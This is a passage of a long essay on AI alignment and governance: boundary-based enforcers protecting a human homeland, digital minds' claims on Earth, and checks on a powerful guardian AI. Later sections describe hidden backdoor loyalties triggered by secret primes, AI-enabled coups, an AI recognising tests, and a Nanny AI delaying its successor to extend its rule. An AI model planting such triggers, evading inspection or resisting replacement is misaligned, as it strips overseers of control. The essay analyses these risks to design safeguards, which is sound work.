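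If parents refuse treatment for a daughter with a curable leukaemia, the boundary enforcer lets her die, because the disease began inside her. If she had caught meningitis from a neighbour, something would have crossed her boundary, and the enforcer might have had a reason to act. Hardly any parent or doctor thinks this difference matters. Treatment would also cross her boundary, since it means putting a needle through her skin. Dalrymple notes that an overzealous guard would stop a surgeon's knife unless it could recognise consent. But a small child can't consent, and someone has to decide whether her parents may refuse for her. Critch treats a fence around a yard as a boundary, which makes the family a system with a boundary too and seems to favour the parents. CEV would probably save the girl, since so many people would want that on reflection, but it could also overrule her parents on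 matters where they have a better case.

The resident who makes a suffering program poses a harder problem for boundaries. Critch's definition covers bacteria and nations, so the enforcer needs to know which systems to protect. Dalrymple's answer is moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, but identifying them already requires a view about what matters. Even if the enforcer accepts that the program is a moral patient, its creator may have written the pain into it from the start, in which case the pain is internal, like the tumour, and nothing ever crosses the program's boundary.

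CEV might not save the program either, because a selfish majority could vote to allow such things. Arbital suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to building the AI to approve or reject the result. If the result was rejected, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the new result was also rejected, the AI would shut down. This check would protect victims only if the contributors were kinder than the majority.

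Economic pressure can empty a homeland without any violation. Suppose outside buyers offer such good prices that 1% of the remaining families voluntarily sell their land and leave each year. After a century, 37% of the families are left, and after two centuries, 13%. Dalrymple's basic share of resources would help, but somebody has to set its size, which could range from enough food for each person to enough land and neighbours to keep a village school open. CEV is supposed to account for future outcomes, so it can change the rules now if people would predictably regret the result. It might also allow a homeland to fade away if nobody wants to live there.

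Finally, suppose 60% of the residents vote to admit enhanced people. If the homeland is a living system and voting is its decision rule, it has opened its own border, just as Alex opened its membrane. But the other 40% may lose the only place where they could live among people like themselves. Their villages and bodies have boundaries too. The mathematics can describe boundaries at each of these levels, but it can't determine which should prevail when they conflict. CEV would weigh how strongly people feel, and might divide the territory so that each side keeps part of it. Since it would be very hard to send the newcomers away again, Yudkowsky's caution about one-way steps gives some reason to begin with a small region.

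The residents could supply the judgements that the limited enforcer lacks. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks when a foetus gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol you can serve someone before it counts as poison. The reader also suggests building systems around the boundaries that existing law protects. The residents' council could then decide that leaving a child to die of a curable disease is a violation, and the enforcer would only have to apply the rule. This seems to me the most promising form of the idea.

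 It would still take judgement to apply phrases like "reasonable care", and the program in the cellar would have no vote.

### Lives under three kinds of guard

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a range of futures with superintelligence, three of which show how much the guard's values matter. The gatekeeper aims only to prevent anyone from making another superintelligence, and otherwise interferes as little as possible. The protector god wants people to be happy, but it acts only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The zookeeper keeps some humans alive for its own reasons, and they feel like zoo animals.

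The girl with leukaemia would fare differently under each enforcer. The gatekeeper has no interest in her. It would also let ordinary digital minds buy up the valley around her, as long as none of them tried to build a superintelligence. The protector god might arrange a remission that her doctors put down to luck. But it would have to let some children die to stay hidden, because people would notice if it cured them all. The zookeeper might cure her without asking her parents, because it wanted healthy specimens.

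A simple boundary rule doesn't clearly distinguish a homeland from a zoo. An enforcer could keep everyone fed and never pierce anyone's skin, yet fence people in as well as keeping strangers out. To prevent this, its instructions would also have to protect the freedom to leave, to raise children and to run one's own affairs, which would lengthen the short list of things it has to value.

### What would show whether boundaries are enough

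Researchers could give several teams the same simulated world and the same formal definition of a boundary, with no moral guidance, and see whether they draw the same boundaries. Agreement would support Critch's hope that very different minds can recognise boundaries. It wouldn't show which boundaries deserve protection, and the teams would probably need criteria beyond the definition to decide that.

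A harder test would ask a capable AI to empty a simulated homeland of its people without breaking any boundary rule. Human judges would review its plans and add a rule to block each one they found appalling. If the AI could find no more appalling plans after twenty rules, a short list might be enough. If it got around the two-hundredth rule as easily as the twentieth, the judges would be relying on values that nobody had managed to write down. A weak planner could also run out of plans early, so that result would mean little unless stronger planners failed too.

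Dalrymple has moved away from formal verification, the approach that made a short list attractive. He directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he announced his departure in April 2026 and has turned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange about whether goodness is a concept that many kinds of mind would naturally form, he says that an AI could in principle be a brilliant strategist with no moral ability. But he now thinks the most efficient way to become such a strategist involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, which would make alignment much easier than he had thought. The opposing thesis is that nobody has yet discovered a concept of goodness that many kinds of mind would naturally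 form.

If Dalrymple is right, an enforcer clever enough to guard Earth would already understand why the leukaemia and the meningitis call for the same response, and developers would gain little by leaving that understanding out. Whether they can make an AI act on a value it understands is a separate problem. The most useful evidence would come from cases unlike anything in the AI's training. Researchers could compare its judgements on these cases with those that people reach after long discussion, and then check whether the AI's judgements stay the same when it has something to gain by changing them.

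## Whether it would keep Earth for humans when other minds want it

An enforcer with good judgement and no selfish motives might still give Earth to other minds. Suppose that ten billion unenhanced humans live there, and that the energy they use could support more than a trillion digital minds with lives just as good. If the enforcer weighs everyone's welfare equally and wants the total to be as large as possible, it has a reason to clear the planet for the digital minds, even if it regrets what that does to the humans.

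### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources such as energy and matter. Such a being doesn't need a higher moral status than a human to qualify. The philosopher Robert Nozick called these beings "utility monsters", a term Shulman and Bostrom avoid because it could be offensive.

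They list nine ways in which digital minds could do this. The most straightforward is needing fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. The trillion above comes from that ratio, which is only an illustration, and the real one could be very different. Rapid copying would add to the effect.

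A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a brain and live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running faster would take more hardware, so speed may not produce much more subjective life from a given amount of matter. But it would let one individual keep benefiting from wealth long after a human had run out of uses for it.

A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having any more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom think evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer could give a digital mind pleasures as strong as those pains, and could also leave out the boredom that makes human pleasures fade.

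The remaining ways depend more on what makes a life go well. If a good life means getting what you want, someone could build a mind with very strong desires, or one whose only desire is already satisfied, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. If it means friendship, knowledge and achievement, digital minds could have more of all three. Much larger or much smaller minds might also be more efficient, since it would be a strange coincidence if human-sized brains were the most efficient possible. Someone who rejects one or two of these ideas would still have to answer the others.

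Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how quickly such a population might appear. The experts were to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. Their median estimate was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. They were much more sceptical about individual giants. Asked how much of the total after ten years would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity, they gave a median answer of 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. But a billion cheap minds of ordinary capacity would be enough to create a conflict over Earth. (Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.)

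The opposite danger is that the enforcer clears Earth for a trillion programs that feel nothing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns that wrongly treating AI systems as beings with welfare could divert essential resources from vulnerable humans and animals. An impartial enforcer that was unsure whether the programs were conscious would have good reason to wait, because it couldn't bring the farmers back. That protection would end once it became confident they were conscious.

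### Everything, nothing or one part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans should transfer all resources to them and, if humans are no longer useful, perish. They don't recommend this. They compare three policies: give humans everything, give super-beneficiaries everything, or give super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

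The split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything for someone who wants the greatest total welfare. It might also be more than 90% as good for ordinary humans as having everything themselves, because an economy of digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. People who don't know which moral view is right, or which side would win a fight, therefore have a strong reason to agree to the split in advance.

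Whether Earth fits within the 0.01% human share depends on which mass is counted. Earth has about 0.0003% of the Solar System's mass, so the share would be enough for 33 Earths. But nearly all that mass is in the Sun. Until somebody can take the Sun apart, it may be fairer to count only the planets. Earth has about 0.22% of their mass, or 22 times the human share. The pressure on an enforcer could therefore be greatest early on, when digital minds have used up the easily accessible rock and can't yet mine a star. Once they reach other stars, Earth becomes a smaller part of what is available.

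Ordinary fair rules could also dispossess the residents without anyone deciding to do so. If every mind received an equal basic income, rapid copying of digital minds would shrink each payment until it could support a digital mind but not a human. If every mind had a vote, digital minds could become an enormous majority and rewrite property law.

### A sanctuary that lets people think clearly

*Sanctuary for Humans* recommends a similar bargain for a different reason. It supposes that people will succeed at AI safety and then have to choose whether to fill the universe with biological humans much like themselves or with something stranger, such as digital humans or posthumans. The stranger future might be thousands or millions of times better, but people can't judge it fairly if choosing it means their own death. The post compares this to reasoning with a gun pointed at you. Guaranteeing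 humans a place on Earth or in the Solar System would remove that threat, and would take up perhaps one star system in a septillion (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

Reserving the Solar System for humans would deprive nearby digital minds of far more than reserving Earth would. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. If humans kept the whole Solar System, digital minds would have to cross interstellar space for most of their building material, whereas they could use the rest of the system if humans kept only Earth and its sunlight. A commenter on that piece doubts that a remotely democratic society would dismantle the Sun, because the vast majority of people will probably want to live on Earth in their physical bodies.

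Readers of the sanctuary post raised several objections. One was that virtual life has advantages besides needing fewer resources. Digital people could live longer, have room for a thousand years of memories, and visit places that physics rules out, such as a box that is bigger on the inside. These advantages make the sanctuary less attractive, but they don't harm anyone who wants to live there.

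Another commenter distinguishes being allowed to live from keeping control of the future. An AI that was only slightly kind might give humans a sanctuary and keep everything else for itself. The post treats the sanctuary as a safe place from which people decide what happens to the rest of the universe, but in this case the AI would already control the rest.

Others argued about how people would make that decision. If each person got a share of the universe, 0.1% of them could use theirs to torture copies of a politician, even if 95% strongly objected. Someone who believes the stars are fake could control many of them. One reader asked how anyone could already have a share, when there was no fixed amount to divide and the concept of a share didn't exist before humans. A sanctuary removes one bias from the decision, but it doesn't make people competent or get them to agree.

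The argument also supports making the promise more strongly than keeping it. Once people have calmly decided what to do with the universe, the guarantee has served its purpose. An enforcer that cared only about getting a good decision could then take Earth back. The post proposes a permanent reservation, so it needs another reason for the enforcer to uphold it after the decision.

### How many people have to stay

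Under Yudkowsky's test of proportion, the people who stay may keep Earth if their share of humanity is at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. How many people must stay depends almost entirely on what you compare Earth with.

| What Earth is a share of | Earth's share | People who must stay, out of 6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Solar System, including the Sun | 0.0003% | 18,000 |
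| Mass of the eight planets | 0.22% | 13 million |
| Mass of the four rocky planets | 51% | 3 billion |
| Light from the Sun | 0.000000045% | 3 |

The test in the top row is Yudkowsky's own. The sunlight figure comes from his *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which uses it for another purpose. If 18,000 people stayed, each would have about 8,000 square kilometres of land, roughly three times the area of Luxembourg. Each person who left would get just as much mass, so this share is less generous than it sounds.

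The people who stay give up their equal shares of the Solar System in return for Earth. If a million stayed, their shares would together have the mass of about 55 Earths. The homeland would then be closer to a trade than a gift, and the people who left would have little reason to complain.

The test works only if the population is counted just once. Suppose 100 million people stay on Earth and the enforcer repeats the count as digital minds multiply. If the Sun is included in what is divided, the residents fail the test when the total population passes 33 trillion, during the 13th doubling from six billion. If only the planets are included, they fail during the third doubling. Yudkowsky's one-time division avoids this, but later minds could reasonably ask why its date should matter so much.

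### An AI that cares for sentient life

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, has said in an interview that companies should aspire to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning every being able to feel. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives the interview's release date as 25 November 2025.

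He thinks this might be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too. Humans understand others partly by using the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, and he suggests this is why they feel some empathy for animals. But that empathy hasn't ended factory farming, and if an AI's empathy comes from resemblance, it may be strongest towards other AIs.

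The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Sutskever, objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. He said there could be trillions and later quadrillions of them, with humans a very small fraction, so caring about sentient life might be a poor way to keep humans in control. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion, but he thought it had merit and wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider.

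How bad this would be for a homeland depends on what caring means. If the AI gave every being an equal share of the Solar System's mass, eight billion humans among a quadrillion minds would be entitled to more than twice Earth's mass. Their combined share would fall below one Earth mass once there were about 2.7 quadrillion minds. If only 100 million humans wanted to stay biological, their combined share would fall below that level much sooner, at the 33 trillion minds given above. But if the AI sent each kilogram wherever it would do the most good, humans might get nothing even while they were still a majority.

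Sutskever acknowledged that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal, such as care for sentient life. He suggested capping the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he didn't know how. A cap would be hard to combine with an enforcer that has to be stronger than every other mind. His long-run answer was for people to become part AI through brain implants, which he said he didn't like and which residents of a homeland would have refused.

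### What could hold the enforcer to the reservation

The conflict would be mild if digital minds eventually had enough resources. A comment on *Digital minds are most of what matters* suggests that extra resources do less and less good, so humans and digital minds could both come close to their maximum happiness by sharing. This is plausible for a fixed population, but more copies can always be made, and each gains a great deal from its first share because it starts with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom call the resulting claims on public support "effectively insatiable". The supply of matter is also limited. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* lists available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe as the only long-run constraints on a superintelligence.

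If demand for resources never ends, Earth won't be safe just because a superintelligence would give up little by sparing it. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. If it left a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, it would lose the same fraction of its solar energy as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault can afford $77, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to. A superintelligence might likewise spare Earth for a weak reason, but it would still need one.

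Commenters on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* disagree about whether an AI would have even weak cosmopolitan values. One points out that humans care slightly about what powerless creatures actually want, and thinks an AI might care enough to leave humans a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another expects that an AI that thought about its values for long enough would stop giving existing minds special consideration and would prefer better ones that could exist. A third likes chickens and wishes them well, but wouldn't mind a future without any.

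A slightly kind AI also protects the residents only if it sets aside a share of resources for each of its values. If it instead maximizes the sum of those values, and a digital life takes 1/120 of the resources of a human one, it would have to value each human life more than 120 times as much as each digital life to leave the residents where they are.

An enforcer that promised to keep Earth for humans could do so however many other minds wanted it, but this depends on why it keeps its promises. If it wants a good reputation, it could break this promise, because minds that want Earth won't think less of it for handing Earth over. If it treats promises as binding whatever the consequences, a trillion new claimants make no difference, though they could still object that nobody consulted them. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that a compromise can look attractive in advance and wrong when it has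 to be carried out. One test they propose is whether people would accept the same arrangement among humans. They note that many people already think it acceptable to protect minorities with expensive needs, and their examples include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

The residents could also say that they were there first. Many moral theories forbid taking people's possessions even when somebody else would benefit more, so under these theories it doesn't matter how many minds want the land. Endless demand does weaken the claim under John Locke's theory, though. He thought people could acquire unowned land if they left enough, and as good, for others, and eventually nothing would be left for newcomers. It is also hard to say who was first. A woman who uploaded was born on Earth just like the neighbour who stayed, and a digital mind may have been running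 in a data centre there before the homeland had a charter. And the residents' claim would protect them only if the enforcer believed in it. Yudkowsky mentions the Native Americans, whose long residence didn't stop Europeans from taking their land.

The remaining reason to keep Earth for humans is special concern for them. Shulman and Bostrom consider the view that a community may favour its own members over outsiders who deserve just as much, as states do when they spend more on their own poor than on poorer foreigners. They warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppression, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The enforcer is also a digital mind itself, so if everyone may favour their own kind, the view would allow it to favour digital minds. If closeness matters instead of kind, the enforcer is probably closer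 to the AIs it works with than to farmers who want to be left alone.

Developers could build concern for humans into the enforcer. If strong enough, that concern would outweigh other minds' endless demand for Earth, but it would also have to be concern for the right thing. An enforcer that loved humanity in general could turn Earth into computers and fill them with digital humans, who might be happier and would certainly be more numerous. To protect the farmers, it would have to care about them in particular, and about what they want for themselves and their children.

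The enforcer could also limit demand for Earth by restricting how much digital minds copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who can produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict births then, so restricting copying by digital minds need not be discrimination. The limit would stop new claimants from appearing, but an enforcer that counted every happy mind not created as a loss would not want to impose it.

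Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. Designing a mind to consent in advance is troubling, much like editing an embryo so that the child always defers to its grandparents. They reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. If the plan worked, the residents would have protectors among the minds most likely to want their land, for as long as each generation of digital minds passed the preference on.

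## What could stop the enforcer from becoming a ruler

Developers could make the enforcer care deeply about the farmers and still get something wrong, so somebody should be able to correct it. But anyone who can correct the enforcer may also be able to rule through it. A council that can stop it from wrongly acting against a hospital can also stop it from protecting a village that voted against the council's wishes. If nobody can correct the enforcer, no tyrant can take it over, but its errors are permanent.

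The dilemma is less severe if several people have to act together. Suppose nine people hold keys to the enforcer. Each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to rule. If the enforcer goes wrong, each has a 70% chance of noticing and using her key. The numbers are illustrative and treat the nine as independent.

| Keys needed | Chance that a would-be ruler gets enough keys | Chance that the keyholders stop a faulty enforcer |
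|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 90% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4% |

Requiring five keys looks like a good compromise, but it could still fail. Someone who can frighten or bribe one keyholder can perhaps do the same to all nine, and a superintelligence might persuade them all that nothing is wrong. The keys also do nothing if the enforcer can ignore them.

Yudkowsky tries to do without permanent keyholders. Under CEV, the system would replace itself or shut down if humanity's extrapolated wishes were against it. Nobody could steal this power of correction, because no human would hold it. But it works only if the AI has understood people's wishes, and the fault that needs correcting may be that it misunderstood them.

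A check constrains the enforcer from outside only if it would still work when the enforcer wanted to get around it. Otherwise, the residents are relying on the enforcer's motives, however well the charter is written.

### A builder with a hidden key

The first people who could misuse the enforcer are the ones who build it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. According to the paper's summary, even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse an order. AIs that could do those jobs would remove this check, and an enforcer would do many of them from its first day.

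Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. The leaders of an institution could openly make its AIs loyal to them alone. Builders could give an AI a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could have the only access to AIs that are superhuman at planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power. A state that founded a homeland might do the first by requiring the enforcer to obey the state's president. Residents could at least read that requirement and object, but they couldn't object to a secret loyalty because the enforcer would seem to serve them all.

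Testing might not reveal an enforcer's hidden loyalty. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss situations that testers can't produce but an AI can easily recognise. Their example uses two very large prime numbers. Multiplying them is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. A dishonest builder could keep the primes secret and store only the product in the enforcer. The enforcer could pass every test for a century and then obey the first person to send it the primes. Two possible remedies are to supervise an AI closely whenever such an input arrives, and to examine its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

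Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These are external checks that people apply before the enforcer has any power. They work only if the auditors are independent of the builder and have tools that can find what the builder has hidden.

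The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian called the AI Nanny, and critics asked whether its developers would secretly program it to obey them. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) replies that anyone who suspected this would probably capture the developers and torture them for the password. That threat might deter developers, but it is not very reassuring, because honest ones would face the same suspicion and have no password to give up. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is much better.

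A builder who did keep a secret key might not stay in charge for long. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who seizes power through AI makes it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power. That person has to trust the AIs and can't easily use other people to watch them. The residents could then be ruled by an AI that neither they nor the builder chose.

### One bit before launch

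Yudkowsky considers a last check on an AI that is about to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes. The programmers would appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the outcome the AI predicts. The Judge could only approve or veto the launch.

The Judge can only say yes or no, because anyone who could ask for changes would be designing the future for everyone else. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the Judge says no, humanity is no worse off. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try perhaps three designs, which gives them about 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3). A team that could go through a thousand designs would have about 10 bits, and could choose a future to suit itself just by saying yes or no.

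The Judge's decision would be very hard because something about even a good future will horrify people today. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at America in 2000. Marriages between black and white people would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. A Judge who rejected whatever shocked her would therefore limit the future to what people today can accept, but one who told herself to be broad-minded might approve a real catastrophe.

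The AI also supplies the preview, so a badly aligned one could show the Judge a happy homeland and build something else, or show her a true picture designed to win her approval. Yudkowsky admits that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely. He isn't sure one would be necessary, but he expects a finished theory of Friendly AI to settle the question. Until then, his rule is not to trust anything before you have seen that it works better than you do.

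If the AI can't act until the Judge has answered, this check constrains the AI from outside, but only until launch. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers must eventually set the AI irrevocably in motion and have no further special role. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when he imagines a critic asking what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

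### Limits in the charter

After the launch, residents would have to rely on the enforcer's charter. A narrow mandate, like the limited enforcer's, makes abuse easier to recognise, because an enforcer that starts setting school curricula is plainly outside it. But the enforcer has to interpret the mandate, and it could treat almost anything as a security matter. Suppose a new political party wants to replace the enforcer with a weaker one. A weaker enforcer might let an attacker through, so the current one could sincerely classify the party as a threat to human survival and ban it.

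The founders could also limit what the enforcer can physically do. For example, they might give it interceptors in orbit but no robots on the ground. It would then struggle with one of its main jobs, stopping a resident from building a dangerous mind in her basement. An enforcer clever enough to defend Earth could also probably build the robots anyway.

Under self-government, residents would run their own courts, taxes and schools. They would stay used to governing, and their journalists and judges could notice when the enforcer went too far. But residents would also need a way to stop it. People have often resisted a government by going on strike or refusing to serve in its army, which works because the government needs them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that other people's inaction can't significantly harm an institution whose AIs do all its essential work. If every farmer in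 the homeland went on strike, for example, they would go hungry without stopping the enforcer.

A right to leave would let people escape a bad enforcer without having to defeat it. On Earth today, a ruler who drives people out loses workers and taxpayers, but the enforcer would lose neither. It might also have a good reason to keep people in. *AGI and Lock-in* includes leaving for unoccupied parts of space, where people could build a rival, among the few things an institution might have to prevent in order to last. If the enforcer lets anyone leave, some of them may come back with weapons.

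The enforcer would have to respect the right to leave if another power strong enough to resist it ran the ships and promised to take anyone who asked. The refugees would still need somewhere to live as unenhanced humans. If the homeland is the only such place, the right to leave is worth much more to someone who is willing to upload than to someone who isn't.

The charter also needs a procedure for changing it. For example, the residents might have to approve a change in two votes, twenty years apart, so that they couldn't give up their protection in a single panic. But not every change should be this hard. Yudkowsky noticed in his own design that if people have to compromise over the rules for changing rules, they may never be able to remove the requirement to compromise. He wanted a sufficiently strong agreement to be able to rewrite the whole starting process, although he was still working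 out the details.

The enforcer could interfere with a vote without touching the ballots, by choosing which dangers to tell people about or by letting a small attack through in the week before polling day. Goertzel's Nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This safeguard doesn't require a vote. The Nanny itself predicts what people would say, and it might wrongly predict that they would agree with it.

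### Several enforcers and open inspection

The founders could build several enforcers and require them to agree. They would all serve one charter, unlike independent powers that hold one another in check. If each of five enforcers has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless machine for a dangerous one, and their errors are independent, the chance that three or more make the same mistake is about 0.12%.

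Agreement among enforcers takes time, which a homeland under attack may not have. One solution is to let any enforcer shoot down an incoming missile alone but require three to agree before any of them can act against a resident. An enforcer that wanted more power could still claim that a resident's house was part of an attack, so somebody would have to check emergency actions afterwards.

How well the vote binds the five enforcers depends on who controls the weapons. If each enforcer has its own, it could ignore the vote, though the other four could try to punish it. If every weapon needs signals from three enforcers to fire, the hardware enforces the vote until one of them secretly builds a weapon without that requirement. Neither arrangement helps if all five want to rule. To make that less likely, the founders would need different teams to build the enforcers, using different methods and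 training data.

Open inspection would let outsiders read the enforcer's reasoning while it works. Inspectors could examine and test a digital mind much more thoroughly than a human official. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest running many copies of an AI through simulated crises. Inspectors could look inside the copies for signs that they were trying to work out whether the crisis was a test. They could also try to change a copy's beliefs directly, so that it was certain nobody was testing it, and see what it did.

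These methods work best when the inspectors are at least as capable as the AI they inspect. A less capable inspector may leave a clue that the AI is being tested, or miss the purpose of a harmful action. Human residents would therefore have to rely on other AIs. They would start with weaker ones they had reason to trust, use many of those to examine a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process up to the enforcer. A hidden flaw could persist through every step.

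Yudkowsky objects to some kinds of openness for a different reason. He guesses that an AI built on people's extrapolated wishes would hurt them if it argued with them, or even showed its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies and just ask the machine. This is a fair worry about an AI that has views on how everyone should live, but it is a weak reason for secrecy about security, because a farmer who asks why the enforcer took her tractor apart isn't asking it how to live.

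Inspection also needs someone who can act on the results. Inspectors who find before launch that the enforcer has a secret loyalty can refuse to switch it on. If they find it fifty years later, they may only be able to publish the finding, unless they also hold keys that still work.

### The AI Nanny and its expiry date

An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad enforcer even if nobody detected the fault. The best-known example is Goertzel's AI Nanny. He wanted it to hold off the Singularity, his term for the radical change that AI far beyond human intelligence would bring, until people understood how to make it go well. He thought the Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stayed friendly while it rewrote itself. He calls the idea odious and says he hates bosses, but he compares the Nanny to government, which he also considers odious and necessary.

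The Nanny would perhaps be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, both online and physical, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run people's homes. It would help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to do its work.

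Goertzel would give the Nanny strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would also have to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misinterpreting its goals. He admits that it might misinterpret this instruction too, and listen to the suggestions without changing anything. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary.

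The handover is hard to reconcile with the Nanny's other duties. As a reader of *Does Humanity Need an AI-Nanny?* objects, the better AI would itself be a threatening technology, and getting it ready would take research and prototypes. If a laboratory builds a promising prototype in year 150, the Nanny has to decide whether it is a successor or a rival to destroy. The Nanny has an interest in calling it a rival, because a successor would replace it.

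Goertzel says people could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries if nobody has found a safe successor when the 200 years are up. This is sensible if the problem is hard. But the Nanny would control the research that might replace it, so it could get one extension after another by holding that research back. His academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny built to forestall the Singularity forever.

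Goertzel doesn't expect the Nanny to cling to power. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks power corrupts only humans. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies mainly to AIs that compete with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such competitors.

That reply doesn't solve the off-switch problem, because even an AI with no rivals can't finish its work after it has gone. A Nanny that had cured every disease except one would have a reason to want a 201st year. It would leave on time only if it cared more about leaving than about curing that disease, so the expiry date also depends on its motives. For the date to hold whatever the Nanny wanted, it would have to depend on something that ran out, such as a fuel or a component that the Nanny couldn't make. It is difficult to think of one that a mind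 with its own factories couldn't replace.

The handover has another drawback for a homeland. After 200 years, a more intelligent successor would replace the Nanny, so the residents would have an even stronger guard that they were less likely to understand. If the enforcer switched itself off instead, they would have no guard.

### How a rule could last a million years

Human regimes have usually ended sooner than their founders wanted. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute such failures to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. They argue that a world institution run by loyal AIs could avoid nearly all of these, because it would have no foreign enemies except possibly aliens, its officials wouldn't die, and no army would mutiny.

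Copying the institution's rules perfectly is the easy part. It could keep copies all over the Earth and replace any that an earthquake or a fire destroyed. Keeping the AIs loyal to those rules is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and their values may shift as they learn. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to prevent this:

- The institution stores an untouched copy of the original AI. When a difficult case comes up, it wakes the copy, explains the facts and asks for a judgment.
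- It wakes several copies, explains the facts to each in a different order, and checks whether they agree.
- It frequently resets working AIs to a state that it has thoroughly tested.
- It has AIs with less exposure to new ideas supervise the ones with more.

If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop its AIs from hearing it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They assume that someone has first solved a fairly simple version of the alignment problem, and they warn that constantly resetting an AI could be very wrong if the AI has interests of its own.

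A million years is still a demanding target. The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's deck of cards, with years in place of arrivals. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the highest probability of failure that an institution can afford in any one year is

*p* = 1 − 0.99^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.00000001,

or about one in 100 million per year. For comparison, *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That is about one in a million per year, a hundred times too high. At that constant rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of getting through a million years. An AI could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blotted out the Sun, but the farmers need their crops, so the enforcer would have to deflect the asteroid.

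Redundancy can meet the target even if each copy of the enforcer has a much worse failure rate. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year. Five copies vote on everything, and the majority repairs any faulty copy at the end of the year. Control fails only if at least three go wrong in the same year. There are ten possible trios, each with about a 1 in a billion chance of failing together, so the chance of control failing in a given year is about 1 in 100 million.

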